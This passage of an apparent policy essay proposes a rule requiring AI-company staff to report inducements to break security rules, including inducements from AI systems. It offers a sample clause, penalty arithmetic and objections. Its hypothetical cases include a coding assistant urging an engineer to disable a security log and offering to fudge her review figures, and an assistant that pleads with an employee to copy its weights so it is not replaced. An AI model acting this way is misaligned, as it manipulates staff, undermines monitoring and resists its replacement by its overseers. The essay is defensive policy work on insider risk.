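The AI system might also read the report, for example if an employee emails security about an assistant that can search everyone's email at the company. If another copy of the same model sorts incoming reports, it could rank hers as unimportant, either deliberately or because of a shared blind spot. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another, which would reduce the risk of shared errors. A narrow trigger would produce few reports, so it is easier to have people report by phone or in person and have a human keep the notes somewhere the system can't reach.

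A human should also decide what happens to the employee. From July 2027, California employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone, according to National Law Review's *From “What Could Go Wrong?” to “No Robo Bosses”*. A human reviewer will have to corroborate the decision with other information. This protects an employee if a system mistakes her report for a confession, but it does not stop a system from suppressing the report.

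### Deadlines, penalties and safe harbor

SEAD 3 requires reports "as soon as possible", which is too vague for AI. An agent can contact many people in an afternoon, and AISI shut down its own misbehaving agents within an hour of its security team noticing them. A deadline of one working day would give an employee time to think and still be short enough for the report to be useful. The 15-day and 72-hour deadlines in state law are for companies, which have to investigate before they file, while an employee only has to report what she saw.

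The penalty for not reporting can be milder than in espionage if the employer runs the AI system, because the employer can keep and review the conversations. In the earlier formula, c < qF, the penalty F had to exceed 160 when the reporting burden c was 8 and the chance of discovery q was 5 percent. If the company reviews enough conversations to find half of all inducements, q rises to 50 percent and any penalty above 16 is enough.

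A high q also makes late reports easier to obtain. With F at 100 and c at 4, an employee who is already late will report if the company waives just over 54 percent of the penalty, compared with more than 99 percent at the earlier q of 5 percent. A company could therefore waive two-thirds of the penalty for employees who report late and still punish delay. None of this helps when the approach comes from a stranger's chatbot on a personal phone, where q is as low as it is for a human recruiter.

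Legal protection for people who report is weaker than it looks. SB 53 protects a disclosure that reveals a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and a report of a refused bribe may reveal neither. It also has no provision for forgiving the employee's own breach. Enforcement may also be slow. Wilson and colleagues report that the government took nearly four years to investigate a retaliation complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower. In a survey they cite from before SB 53, AI employees often did not know of any reporting channel or feared retaliation. One respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A lawsuit is a poor remedy for such consequences, so the employer's own promise matters more.

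The changes to the espionage model come to this:

| Part of the duty | SEAD 3 | A version for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Holders of clearances and sensitive positions | Staff and contractors with power over AI systems |
| Trigger | Foreign contacts, and attempts to obtain secrets | An inducement to break a rule, from anyone |
| Recipient | The sponsoring agency | A human security officer, or an outside body |
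| Deadline | As soon as possible | One working day |
| Penalty | Up to loss of clearance | Workplace discipline for deliberate silence |
| Safe harbor | None in SEAD 3, some credit in SEAD 4 | Full for prompt reports, partial for late ones |

### A sample clause

An AI company could put the following in its staff rules.

1. This duty applies to employees and contractors who can change an AI system's access, permissions or monitoring, or copy its weights.
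2. You must report any message that offers you a personal benefit, threatens you, or appeals to your sympathy or loyalty, if it also asks you to break a security rule. It does not matter whether the sender is a person or an AI system.
3. You need not report ordinary suggestions, mistakes, or anything you provoked in an authorized test. You also need not report advice to take a concern to a regulator, the police or any other body to which the law lets you disclose it.
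4. Tell the security officer by phone or in person by the end of your next working day, and keep the message. You may go to the outside body named in these rules instead.
5. If you report on time, we will not punish you for receiving the message or for anything you did because of it, unless you knowingly put someone in danger. If you report late, but before anyone asks, we will waive two-thirds of any penalty. We may discipline you if you recognized such a message and deliberately kept quiet.

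Suppose an engineer at this company is moving a database, and her coding assistant suggests breaking company rules by switching off the security log, which is slowing the job down. She should refuse, and she may want to flag the suggestion as a fault. But she has no duty to report it, because the assistant has offered her only a faster job and has not threatened her or appealed to her feelings. If the assistant adds that it could quietly improve her figures before her performance review, it has offered her a personal benefit, and she must report the offer.

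A technician at a data center gets a message from a stranger offering him $5,000 for a copy of a model's weights. The stranger replies instantly at any hour. The stranger could be a spy who uses AI to write, a criminal, or an AI agent with access to somebody's money. The technician doesn't have to work out which. He reports the offer the next morning, and the security officer can then warn everyone else with access to the weights.

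Suppose an operations engineer works nights and has told the company's internal assistant about her divorce. One night it tells her that a new version will replace it next week, that only she understands it, and that she could save it by keeping a copy of its weights. She is moved and makes the copy. By lunchtime she regrets it and calls the security officer, who recovers the copy. Because she reported on time and did not knowingly endanger anyone, a clause in the company's reporting rule protects her from punishment. The clause applies whether the assistant wanted to survive or was only continuing a familiar kind of story.

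Now suppose the assistant never asked the employee for help. She read about its replacement in a company memo, felt sorry for it and copied its weights on her own initiative. Like Aldrich Ames, she volunteered, so there was no message to report. Even if the assistant had asked, she might have kept quiet because she believed that helping it was right, as Ana Montes believed about helping Cuba. A duty to report could therefore miss people who act out of sympathy for AI systems. The company would need other defenses, such as requiring a second person to approve any copy of the weights.

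### Objections to the duty

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a colleague, so a duty to report raises serious privacy concerns. A company that learned of an inducement might want to read the whole conversation, including the engineer's account of her divorce. The sample clause requires her to hand over only the message itself, which protects her privacy but makes her story harder to check. On personal devices, the company should accept that limit. The problem is harder on the company's own systems, because penalties can be mild when discovery is likely, and discovery is likely there because the company reviews staff conversations. Dickinson Wright's *The Boss Is Watching. Now The Law Is Watching The Boss* (2026) describes a package of California bills, signed at the end of September 2026, that restricted how employers use AI to monitor staff. A company could limit the intrusion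 by searching only for requests to break security rules and having a person read only the surrounding lines.

The duty could also restrict speech. A law that made private citizens report their conversations would raise a compelled-speech question under the First Amendment. The amendment restrains governments but not private employers, which is one reason to begin with staff rules. A company's rule could still do harm if it made people afraid to discuss whether AI systems deserve moral concern. The sample clause avoids this by applying only when an AI system asks someone to break a security rule, so staff would not have to report an assistant that merely argues for its own rights.

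The duty to report needs an explicit exception for whistleblowing. If an AI assistant finds evidence of fraud in a company's accounts and urges an employee to tell a regulator, the company might call that an appeal to break its confidentiality rules. Pistillo and colleagues list whistleblowing by AI models among the behaviors that could amount to a leak. But if the employee had to report the suggestion, she would be warning her employer that a complaint might be coming. A malicious system could disguise a request for secrets as whistleblowing, but the exception is still worth keeping because it covers only disclosures to bodies that may lawfully receive them.

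The clause would place little burden on employers at five reports a day or fewer. The optional reports could go through a button like the one in the phishing study, where users did not tire of reporting over 15 months. Optional reports could still overwhelm a small company, which might have to share a reporting service with others.

A harder objection to answer is that nobody has yet documented the problem the duty is meant to solve, since no publicly known AI system has recruited a real insider for its own aims. This is a good argument against a broad law with heavy penalties, but a weaker one against a staff rule that places little burden on employees and would also catch human recruiters. A developer could test the rule with fake inducements, some from its own assistant and some from strangers, as long as it didn't hold anyone's response against them.
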